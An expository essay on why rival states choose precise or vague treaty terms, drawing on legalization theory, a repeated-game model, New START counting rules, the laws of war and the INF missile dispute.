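# Precise and flexible commitments in agreements between rival states

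## What makes a commitment between states precise or flexible?

International agreements are promises between governments about what they will do, such as how many missiles they will keep, what tariffs they will charge, or how much of a gas they will let their factories release. Some agreements contain hundreds of pages of definitions and numbers, while others contain only a few general phrases. Political scientists who study international relations try to explain why negotiators choose precise or general wording. Agreements between rival states are the hardest case. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties during the Cold War although neither trusted the other and no court had authority over both. Governments that wanted to limit how many decisions states and firms hand to AI systems would also have to choose between precise and general wording.

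A vague commitment can cover more conduct than a precise one, but it leaves more room to dispute whether a state has complied. For example, two nuclear-armed states might each promise to deploy no more than 1,500 long-range warheads, or they might each promise to exercise restraint in deploying them. If one state goes from 1,400 warheads to 1,600, it has exceeded the cap, and the two can argue only about the count. Under the promise of restraint, its rival can still complain, but the state can plausibly answer that it had planned to build 2,000, that the other side was building faster, or that 1,600 is modest for a country with its enemies. If the state instead goes from 900 to 1,450, its rival has grounds for complaint only under the promise of restraint.

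The United States and Russia recently moved from roughly a precise cap to a vague promise. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic nuclear arms, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes the handshake deal that reportedly remained, in which the two sides agreed to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Each side would have to decide for itself what "drastic" meant.

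### Obligation, precision and third-party delegation

Most research on this subject borrows its vocabulary from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), published in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. The paper defines an agreement's legalization as the degree to which it has the features of law, and measures it along three dimensions.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds a state. A legally bound state must perform in good faith even after its preferences change, and it owes reparation if its breach causes injury. If accused of a breach, it must defend itself by appealing to the commitment's text, purpose and history, not its own preferences. The rule that a diplomatic mission's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place is an example of strong obligation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration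 on security and cooperation in Europe, is at the weak end of the range. Its signatories denied that it legally bound them by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty.

The more precise a commitment is, the less room its wording leaves for reasonable disagreement about what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Abbott and colleagues graded precision in steps, from terms that leave only narrow questions of interpretation down to terms so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. They put many real treaty commitments toward the bottom, including the promise in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race, and a North American side agreement under which each party is to provide for "high labor standards". They argue that negotiators usually choose vague words on purpose, because of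 politics at home and abroad.

Third-party delegation is the authority that states give to a court, an arbitrator or a treaty body to interpret or apply an agreement. It ranges from none, where the parties bargain between themselves, through mediation and non-binding arbitration, to courts whose judgments are binding. Bradley and Kelley's *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008) defines delegation more broadly, as any case in which two or more states authorize an international body to make decisions or take actions. It lists eight kinds of authority that states can delegate, including monitoring, setting agendas, giving research advice and judging disputes.

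Writers on AI use "delegation" in a different sense, to mean people handing decisions, or steps in making them, to AI systems. The longer names "third-party delegation" and "AI delegation" distinguish the two senses, which can occur together. For example, states might authorize an inspectorate (third-party delegation) to enforce a limit on what their armed forces leave to machines (AI delegation).

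### Eight combinations

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can, in principle, vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. Abbott and colleagues simplified each dimension to "high" or "low" and found examples of all eight combinations.

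| Row | Obligation | Precision | Third-party delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | European Community law; World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property; International Criminal Court |
| II | High | Low | High | Antitrust articles of the European Economic Community |
| III | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
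| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, a UN program for sustainable development |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | UN specialized agencies; World Bank |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Spheres of influence; balance of power |

US–Soviet arms control belongs in row III because its treaties are binding and their terms are exact, but no judge applies them. The ozone regime moved from row V to row III, which shows how precision can change while the other two dimensions stay roughly the same. The 1985 Vienna Convention was legally binding but consisted mostly of general exhortation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added elaborate and exact rules, but still gave no outside body significant authority to apply them.

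Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that their coding is rough. They describe the Helsinki Final Act as "moderately precise" but have to enter it in the table as high. The order of the rows also depends on their judgment that obligation should count most, third-party delegation next and precision least. This is why vague European antitrust law, backed by a court, ranks above a minutely detailed arms treaty. They ask readers not to treat the order as strict. Elsewhere in the article, they call precision an especially significant hallmark of legalization between states because international courts are few and states seldom use them, so precision is unlikely to be the least important dimension for the rivals in row III.

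Precision, obligation and delegation are less separate in practice than in theory. Abbott and colleagues cite a US State Department manual's guidance that very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, often reflect an intent not to be legally bound. A lawyer may therefore read low precision as evidence of low obligation. Greater precision can also limit the authority delegated to a third party. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of every offense because it wanted to keep the court's authority narrow. Loose definitions would have left the judges to decide what they covered. Bradley and Kelley make the general point that precise terms indicate a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation.

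### Rules and standards

The difference between the cap and "restraint" matches an older legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance which conduct is forbidden, such as driving faster than 50 miles per hour. A standard uses a general term, such as "reckless" driving, that someone must interpret case by case. A legislature usually decides what a rule forbids before anyone acts, while a court usually decides what a standard forbids afterwards, based on the facts of the case.

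Standards work well enough inside countries. American antitrust law has long rested on a ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have built a large and fairly predictable body of precedent around that phrase. The European Economic Community's founding treaty combined a precise rule with a standard in a single article. Its drafters banned agreements that fix prices, which they could foresee, and also agreements that distort competition, because they could not foresee everything. They left the European Court to decide what counted as distortion.

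A standard works differently when there is no court to interpret it. Abbott and colleagues observe that, among most states, the actors who interpret an imprecise norm are usually those whose conduct it is supposed to govern, and no world legislature exists to overturn a self-serving reading. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of the same special issue, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues write that interpretation under weakly legalized agreements takes place "in national capitals". Under this self-interpretation, each state decides for itself what a commitment means and whether it has complied. A standard assumes that somebody suitable will decide later what is forbidden, but when two rivals have no common judge, the accused and the accuser each decide separately. That is a large part of why rivals so often choose precise terms.

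The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes how much detail a law contains from when it gets its content, both in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) and in a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterward; either can be short or detailed. A treaty could list twelve factors for judging whether a deployment shows restraint, each with its own paragraph, and the signatories would still not know what they may build until somebody weighed the factors. A ban on placing any nuclear weapon in orbit takes one line and leaves little to weigh. A negotiator who wants to prevent later quarrels should therefore care more about what the text settles in advance than about its length. Abbott and colleagues similarly note that precise sets of rules are often, but by no means always, dense.

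### Precision and strictness

A commitment can be precise without being demanding. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this in a footnote with an example they credit to the legal philosopher Fred Schauer. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour, a sign setting a limit of 55 is precise but won't change their speed. A sign reading "drive slowly" is vague, but it is stricter if these drivers take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, because they will then slow to 40.

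A precise cap of 1,500 warheads requires no change from a state that has 1,100 and plans no more. Drafters can also use exact language to weaken a commitment, by writing careful exceptions and loopholes into it. Abbott and colleagues therefore left strictness out of their definition of legalization. A non-binding declaration and a treaty could have the same wording and prescribe the same conduct, but differ in legalization.

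George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007). A high rate of compliance therefore may not show that an agreement changed what states did. For example, every state would comply with a precise cap set above what any of them planned.

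But the driving example assumes that drivers read "slowly" in good faith and in much the same way. Abbott and colleagues do not expect that to be typical. They think that for most terms that require or prohibit something, general wording lets the parties deliberately interpret it in their own interest, unless the agreement gives someone else the job of interpreting it. A driver who is late for work has a reason to count 50 as slow, and governments in an arms race have stronger reasons to read terms in their own favor.

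### Vague wording and other kinds of flexibility

Diplomats often call a loosely worded agreement flexible, and in one sense it is: the parties can stretch it over new circumstances without changing a word. But negotiators can also write exact duties and add clauses that let the agreement adjust. These clauses are flexibility devices. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, surveys a great many, of which the following are common:

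- A reservation lets a state join while exempting itself from a particular provision.
- A phase-in brings duties into force by stages.
- An escape clause lets a party suspend a duty in certain circumstances without breaking the agreement.
- An amendment procedure lets the parties change the text together.
- A time limit ends the agreement on a set date unless the parties extend it.
- A withdrawal right lets one party leave, usually after giving notice.

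The devices above are formal, meaning that the drafters wrote them down and everybody can see when a state uses one. Helfer's survey lists each state's own reading of ambiguous terms among informal practices, in the same column as plain noncompliance. The difference matters a good deal to a suspicious rival, because a state has to announce that it is invoking an escape clause but can adopt a convenient reading of "restraint" without announcing anything. It may also sincerely believe that it has not departed from the agreement.

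Abbott and colleagues also distinguish vague wording, which makes an agreement less precise, from escape clauses, which weaken its obligation because the state is bound only some of the time. An escape clause leaves the underlying duty as precise as before, so a cap of 1,500 warheads is equally exact with or without an emergency exception.

The provisions that make an agreement flexible can themselves be exact or vague. Under the European human rights convention, governments may restrict certain rights in an emergency, but the drafters defined those exceptions quite closely and a court supervises their use. Most arms control agreements, including many with exact numerical limits, contain a much looser provision, copied from the 1963 test ban. It allows a party to withdraw if that party decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

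How easily a state can leave an agreement is also separate from how much room the terms give it while it stays, so an agreement can combine loose duties with a slow exit, or tight duties with a quick one. Huikuri (2023) distinguishes substantive flexibility from flexibility in exit clauses, which determines how long a state is stuck in an agreement. The American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after a presidential election whose winner had promised to rejoin on his first day in office. Because the exit procedure was slow, the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days.

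### Is this too narrow an idea of law?

Within a year, the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the international lawyer Stephen Toope challenged the three dimensions in *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), calling the definition "unnecessarily narrow". They saw law as a broad social phenomenon rooted in the practices and beliefs of societies, and thought "legal bureaucratization" better described what the special issue had measured.

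Finnemore and Toope object that the definition leaves too much out, above all customary law, the obligations that grow out of what states habitually do and regard as binding. They also question its emphasis on precision, pointing to areas of international law where vague norms have had a strong influence. For example, states draw maritime boundaries on the basis of "equity" and accept a very broad duty not to let their territory be knowingly used to harm another state. They argue that extra precision can even backfire if detailed and inflexible rules deter governments that would otherwise have joined.

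Finnemore and Toope also found support in the special issue. Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink had compared three areas of human rights law in Latin America. Compliance was worst on torture, the most legalized area, and best on democratic governance, the least legalized. Three areas in one region make a small sample, and holding an election is very different from stopping secret abuse in police cells, so the comparison cannot show that legalization does harm. It does count against the simple belief that more precise and binding law produces better behavior, though Abbott and colleagues had not claimed this. They defined legalization by the features of agreements and left out its effects so that others could investigate them. Finnemore and Toope recognized this, but argued that if the concept was supposed to guide research, a result like this one should have prompted Abbott and colleagues to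 rethink it.

Finnemore and Toope's deepest objection is about obligation. Abbott and colleagues say that legal obligation brings the procedures and arguments of international law into play, but not where the obligation comes from. Finnemore and Toope consider this circular. They think states feel bound by law they regard as legitimate, and that legitimacy depends on whether states took part in making the law, whether they see why it is needed, and whether it meets certain tests of legality.

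*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), by the editors of the special issue, objected that the critics had offered no broader definition that was still coherent, and no research design to test the critics' many empirical claims. Toope later took up the theoretical half of that challenge with the lawyer Jutta Brunnée. Their book *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* argues that legal obligation is what makes law distinctive, and that most accounts pay remarkably little attention to how it arises.

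The critics seem to have the stronger argument about obligation. The two sides disagree less about precision than the tone suggests, because Finnemore and Toope's own tests of legality include clarity. Their maritime example is also of limited use as a guide to rivals. The principle of equitable boundaries comes from a 1969 judgment of the International Court of Justice, and judges and arbitrators have continued to apply it, but the Soviet Union and the United States had no judges or arbitrators to apply such principles for them.

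Finnemore and Toope's further criticism, that the special issue barely discusses security, is harder to answer. Its case studies cover Europe, North America, the Asia-Pacific, money, trade and human rights. US–Soviet arms control appears in the table of eight combinations, but no chapter examines how those treaties became so exact or what that exactness achieved.

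## Why do rivals with no common judge write detailed terms?

The usual explanation for the exactness of US–Soviet arms treaties starts with the fact that each side had to interpret the terms itself. Rivals with no common judge must also punish breaches themselves. Abbott and colleagues note that international law lets an injured state answer a breach with proportionate measures, such as reprisals or the withdrawal of an equivalent concession. A government that misreads its rival may therefore punish a state that has kept its word, or overlook a breach and so invite another.

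Vague wording makes both mistakes more likely. Suppose two states promise not to "significantly expand" their missile forces, and one of them replaces forty old missiles with forty new ones that each carry three warheads instead of one. Its leaders may be cheating and expect to get away with it because a replacement is arguably not an expansion, or they may sincerely believe that the promise concerns the number of missiles. The rival's intelligence service sees the same forty missiles in either case, so it learns very little about whether the other government is cheating. If the two states had capped warheads and agreed how to count them, an honest government would have known where to stop, and a dishonest one could not have used the wording as an excuse.

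*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) describes the same difficulty in the laws of war, which enemies have to enforce on each other while they fight. The political scientist James Morrow calls the difficulty of telling exactly what the other side is doing "noise." A state that retaliates hard against every apparent violation may start a spiral that neither side wanted, because its enemy may mistake the retaliation for a new violation. But if a state never responds, its enemy has little reason to keep its own soldiers in line.

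Early in 1942, the United States and its allies pressed Japan to observe the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, which Japan had not ratified. Japan said it would comply *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes), which left Japan to decide what changes were necessary. It did not come close to complying. But the prison camps lay behind Japanese lines, so the Allies would have struggled to check even an exact promise.

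Morrow argues that treaties on war have grown more detailed because specific rules help enemies share an understanding of what each rule requires. He adds that no treaty can anticipate every situation. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, agrees that unclear rules can make cooperation break down, but warns that precise rules are hard to write in advance.

### The two errors in a repeated game

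A small repeated game shows how the two errors combine. Its numbers are invented. In each round, two states choose whether to comply with an arms limit or cheat, and each state's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 3 | 0 |
| **State cheats** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, cheating pays better whatever the rival does. Only the fear of losing future cooperation can hold the two states back.

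Neither state sees the other's choice directly, but both hear a public alarm, such as a report of suspicious construction at a missile base. The alarm rings with probability *a* if both comply (a false alarm) and with probability *b* if one cheats. Once it rings, both states arm in every later round. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. At *δ* = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

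It is easiest to measure everything as a gain over mutual arming, which pays 1 per round. Mutual restraint then gains each state 2 per round, and cheating on a restrained rival gains 4. Let *W* be the total value to each state of an agreement that is still alive. If both comply, each gains 2 now, and the agreement survives into the next round with probability 1 − *a*:

*W* = 2 + *δ*(1 − *a*)*W*, which gives *W* = 2 / (1 − *δ*(1 − *a*)).

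A state that cheats once and then returns to compliance gains 4 now, but the agreement survives with probability 1 − *b*. Its total is 4 + *δ*(1 − *b*)*W*. (It is enough to check a single lapse, because in a game like this a state that cannot profit from one lapse cannot profit from a series of them.) Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*δ*(*b* − *a*)*W* ≥ 2.

The left side is the added risk of collapse multiplied by the value of what the cheat would lose. The right side is the immediate profit from cheating. Substituting for *W* and rearranging gives

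*δ* ≥ 1 / (1 + *b* − 2*a*).

Suppose a precise term produces few false alarms and reveals most cheating, with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.8. Restraint can then last if the discount factor is at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59. If a vague term produces more false alarms and reveals less cheating, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, the required discount factor is 1. Any state that values the next round even slightly less than this one will then cheat.

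False alarms count twice in the formula because they narrow the difference in risk between complying and cheating, and they shorten the life of the agreement, which leaves a cheat with less to lose. Two honest states would go 20 rounds on average before the first false alarm under the precise term, and a little over three under the vague one. With these numbers, precise wording helps more by reducing false alarms than by catching more cheating. Cutting the vague term's false-alarm rate to 0.05 without changing detection would lower the required discount factor from 1 to 0.67, while raising detection to 0.8 without changing false alarms would lower it only to 0.83.

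The result also depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If mutual restraint gave each state a payoff of 4 instead of 3, the same vague term would hold at any discount factor above about 0.63. States with little to gain from cheating can accept loose wording. This is one reason to expect the most exact terms between serious rivals.

### What the game leaves out

Permanent collapse is a harsh response to one alarm, and real governments usually do something milder. Suppose instead that both states arm for two rounds after an alarm and then return to the agreement. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the precise term, this is enough to deter cheating, and each state averages about 2.84 per round, compared with 2.38 if the first alarm ends cooperation for good. Under the vague term, it does not deter cheating, because it takes less from a cheat than permanent collapse, which was already too weak.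 A better remedy would be an alarm that identified the culprit, because that state alone could then make a concession while the agreement continued.

The game also assumes that both governments receive the same warning of a possible breach, but they may not when each interprets the agreement for itself. One government may see a breach where the other sees routine modernization, and the accused state will then see the punishment as an unprovoked attack on the agreement. In this respect, the game probably makes vague terms look better than they are.

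This account may also make precise terms look too good, because the chance of an alarm does not depend on wording alone. Even an exact cap will catch few cheats if nobody can see the objects it limits, and inspection good enough to catch them may expose military secrets. Governments can also ask for an explanation before they punish anyone, and many arms treaties set up a consultative commission where they can do so.

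### Why "no gas" is easier than "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how enemies manage to limit a war when they can hardly talk to each other (Schelling 1980). He took poison gas as an example. A rule allowing "some gas" leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. The two sides might have limited gas to military targets, to defending forces or to attacks that followed a warning, and some of those limits might even have been fairer to both. But each side could only guess which limit the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit at all. "No gas" was the one rule that each side could expect the other to think of.

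Schelling concluded that enemies trying to limit a war recognize differences of kind more easily than differences of quantity. In Korea, the two sides could recognize a line between atomic weapons and all others, but would have found it much harder to settle tacitly on a maximum size for atomic weapons. When the United States helped the French in Indochina, it could show that it was sending equipment and no people. If it had sent some troops, it would have had trouble convincing anyone that it would send only a limited number.

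Schelling was writing about tacit bargaining, so his argument doesn't count against arms treaties that permit a specific number of warheads, even though 1,550 is no more natural a stopping place than 1,500 or 1,600. In a later book, *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts, he wrote that tacit bargaining leaves "little room for fine print". He thought that negotiators with enough time and legal help could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. A treaty limit can be just as arbitrary, because the number becomes conspicuous once both governments have signed it.

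A numerical limit on weapons requires a longer text than a complete ban. One confirmed weapon is enough to breach a ban, but to apply a cap of 1,550, the parties have to agree on what counts as one weapon.

Even a complete ban must define what it covers, and drafters can get the definition wrong. In an 1899 declaration at The Hague, governments banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, and Germany claimed that it had not broken the ban because it had fired no projectile. Britain and France replied with cylinders of their own. Morrow dates the first breach of the explicit ban on gas shells to February 1916, by France. A ban on all use of poison gas would have been simpler and harder to evade, and the difference between shells and cylinders mattered little to the soldiers breathing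 the gas.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and neither side used it on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Schelling thought the protocol had offered a rule that both sides could keep if they chose to, and that the threat of retaliation in kind, rather than their signatures, made them choose to keep it.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows how much text rivals may need to ensure that they interpret a number the same way. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and heavy bombers.

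Deployed warheads can be hard to count. A missile may carry fewer warheads than it has room for, and a bomber may ordinarily have no nuclear weapons on board but be able to load many quickly. The negotiators therefore agreed on counting rules, which turn what inspectors can observe into a number under a treaty limit. For missiles, the parties counted the reentry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere) mounted on each one. (Under the START treaty of 1991, they had instead assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile.) For bombers, they counted one warhead per deployed aircraft.

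The bomber rule plainly undercounted warheads, because an American B-52 can carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles. A state could therefore comply fully and still have well over 1,550 warheads ready for use. But both sides could apply the rule and reach the same total, which mattered more than accuracy for avoiding false accusations.

The parties also gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique code of letters and numbers. They exchanged lists of these weapons and their locations twice a year, and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and check whether it carried the number of reentry vehicles the host had declared.

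These notifications and inspections addressed both errors in the game. If an American analyst saw a Russian missile at an unexpected site, a notification might explain it and prevent a false alarm. A Russian commander who wanted to hide extra warheads on a missile had to worry that inspectors would choose that missile.

The treaty's wording also depended heavily on the rest of the system, including inspections. The parties halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The cap of 1,550 was still exact, but the US State Department reported that it could no longer determine whether Russia was below it. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the agreed definitions and counting rules lapsed with the cap. The reported promise to do nothing "drastic" included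 no new definitions or counting rules.

The two superpowers sometimes preferred less exact wording. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes how they agreed on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to other states. The United States had trained NATO allies' forces to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. It loosened the wording of the treaty's first two articles so that they would not prohibit this, and in late 1966 the Soviet Union stopped pressing for language that would. Both governments cared more about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than about settling their argument over NATO.

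This does not fit the argument from self-interpretation very well, but the circumstances were unusual. The loose wording let the two sides leave a known disagreement unresolved. It did not hide cheating, because Moscow already knew about the NATO arrangements. The case for detail is stronger when a state fears conduct it cannot easily see or classify.

### Clarity or control in the laws of war?

Few nuclear arms treaties exist, and much of the evidence about compliance with them is secret. The laws of war provide many more cases of enemies enforcing rules on each other. Morrow and Hyeran Jo examined wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each state had treated the other on nine subjects. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War, for example, is one case. They rated how serious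 and frequent the violations were, whether central authorities were responsible, and how clearly the acts broke the relevant treaty.

Morrow then grouped the cases into four levels of compliance. In the 2009 draft of his book, he reports 947 cases, excluding those about declarations of war. Compliance was full in 41 percent, high in 32 percent, and low in 21 percent. In the remaining 6 percent, violations were both grave and frequent.

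Enemies tended to comply to similar degrees. In more than 90 percent of the cases Morrow could match, the two sides' compliance ratings were no more than one level apart. These ratings cover whole wars, so they cannot show which act provoked which. Morrow estimates that once one side had committed a first violation, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days, but he found no sign of exact tit-for-tat. Each side's compliance depended more closely on the other's when both had ratified the relevant treaty, which fits his view that an enemy learns what to expect when a state ratifies.

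The subject of the rule mattered at least as much. The table lists subjects from best to worst overall compliance. For each, it gives Morrow's counts of pairs and the people he considers able to commit violations on their own.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | Pairs with a violation by at least one side | Who can break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | Commanders who release the weapons |
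| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 21 | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | Pilots |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 | Individual soldiers |

How Morrow and Jo filled gaps in the record exaggerates the contrast. When they had no evidence about how one side treated civilians, prisoners or the wounded, they assumed it had committed some violations, reasoning that even disciplined armies do. When they found no report that a state had used chemical weapons, they counted it as complying, even if it had never owned any. Morrow reran his main analysis without the assumed violations and reports similar patterns.

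The order of the subjects could be due to clarity, since "no gas" is an easier rule to recognize than a duty to spare civilians where possible. It could also be due to central control, the explanation Morrow favors. A soldier cannot use gas unless a commander supplies it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) had already reported that compliance is worse on subjects where individuals have more scope to commit violations.

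Chemical weapons do not help distinguish between the explanations, because the rule is clear and control is also central. Prisoners of war and aerial bombing provide a better test. The treaties on prisoners are detailed, and their central prohibition on killing people who have surrendered is about as clear as a rule can be, but compliance was poor. No treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force, so Morrow and Jo had to judge conduct against a 1938 draft that nobody signed, yet the record was better than for prisoners. If clarity were the main reason for compliance, the record should have been better for prisoners than for aerial bombing.

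Morrow's direct test of clarity is less helpful. He writes that the clarity of a violation had little real effect on how strongly the victim responded, except where the two sides had not both ratified the treaty, but later in the same chapter he writes that states responded more strongly to clear violations. He had few doubtful cases to work with, since only ten violations between states that had both ratified were in clear legal dispute. He also measured how plainly an act broke the law rather than how precisely the law was written, and some acts, such as a massacre of prisoners, are clear violations under almost any wording.

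In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's finished book, the legal scholar Adam Chilton found it hard to follow how Morrow had tested each hypothesis. He also doubted how far the results would apply in the future, because wars between states have become less common and nearly every state has ratified the main Geneva Conventions. If every state has ratified a treaty, an enemy can learn little from ratification about which states intend to comply.

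Central control therefore explains Morrow's pattern better than clarity does, although clear rules may still have helped. In the repeated game, undisciplined soldiers would raise the rate of false alarms whatever the treaty's wording. Even when exact wording settles whether an act was forbidden, the victim cannot tell from it whether the enemy government ordered the act. There is much less doubt about government responsibility for long-range nuclear missiles, because soldiers do not deploy them on their own initiative. Precise terms therefore had a better chance of working in New START than in the rules on prisoners.

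## What makes a precise term checkable?

A precise term is checkable if another party could detect a breach with evidence it can realistically obtain. The limit in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was about as exact as negotiators can write, but it was not checkable. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with a range capability of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the abridged text in the Los Angeles Times (1987), they also agreed to determine range by how far a missile flies in its standard mode until its fuel runs out. In 2019 the United States left the treaty over a Russian missile whose range the two sides could not agree on.

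### A quarrel about a fact

The American case against Russia concerned the 9M729, a cruise missile that Russia fires from a mobile launcher. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the case as Coats presented it to reporters in November 2018. It depended on an exception in the treaty that let a party test a missile at forbidden ranges from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, which helped to disguise the tests.

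Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its Russian name in late 2017, and then gave the missile's range as 480 kilometers. At a briefing in January 2019, a Russian general said that every surface-to-surface missile test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the limit. The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), pointed out that this contradicted the American account, unless the general's phrase excluded naval missiles. Podvig wanted the United States to say exactly which part was false, but did not expect it to.

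The Russians displayed the launcher and the tube that holds the missile, but not the missile. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts Of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* noted that nobody could readily verify by eye what was in the tube, especially from a satellite. American analysts had taken six years to find a violation. In 2014 the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested this was because either they had disagreed about the missile's range or the early flights had stayed under the limit.

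Neither government disputed what 500 kilometers meant, so the exact wording left them arguing only about the facts. But the evidence was in Russian test records and American intelligence files. The United States had given Russia details of the tests, including coordinates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more so that it could work out how the Americans had detected the violation. A full answer might have convinced other governments, but it would also have helped Russia hide future tests.

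Better public evidence came six years after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes fragments marked 9M729 from an October 2025 strike on a Ukrainian village more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory. A military source put the missile's flight at over 1,200 kilometers. Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, so the strike does not prove how far it could fly while the treaty was in force, but it makes the figure of 480 kilometers hard to believe.

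The precision was still worth something. Under the INF Treaty, Russia had to commit itself to a number, which later evidence could contradict.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Russia could have let American inspectors take a 9M729 missile apart. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state might refuse such an inspection even if it had complied, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

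Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state either offers a division of whatever the two are disputing or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or building weapons of its own. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can secretly invest in weapons. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success becomes obvious at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its weapons as leverage. If the investment fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when the other state has opened itself to monitoring.

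In an arms control deal, one state refrains from arming and the other rewards it with better offers. The first state will not cheat secretly if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

*S* is the surplus from the deal, or what the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict. *G* is how much better off a state that cheats would be with its new weapons than if the other state caught and punished it. As before, *δ* is the weight a state gives to the next round. The left side is the surplus multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal, either because the weapons work and everyone sees them or because the attempt fails and the other state detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

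The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends heavily on *G*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disputed issues are worth 1 per round, *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.1 and *S* = 0.53. The watching state then needs a detection probability of about 8 percent per round if *G* is 2, and about 50 percent if *G* is 4.

A total ban is easier to recognize than a partial limit and, as Schelling points out, easier to agree on, but it can require closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman argue that, for a country with advanced nuclear technology, a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a secret first bomb changes the balance of power far more than a secret hundred-and-first.

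Two rival states can agree to limit arms without inspections if the watching state's own spies and satellites are likely enough to detect a violation. Otherwise the state that might arm has to admit inspectors, and what they learn may help their government attack it or outbuild it. If they learn enough, their government would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to assure the watching state without endangering the other. Suppose inspectors must visit twelve bases a year to have an adequate chance of catching a violation, but a map of any eight would let their air force destroy most of the host's missiles. No inspection schedule would satisfy both governments, however precisely they had worded the limit.

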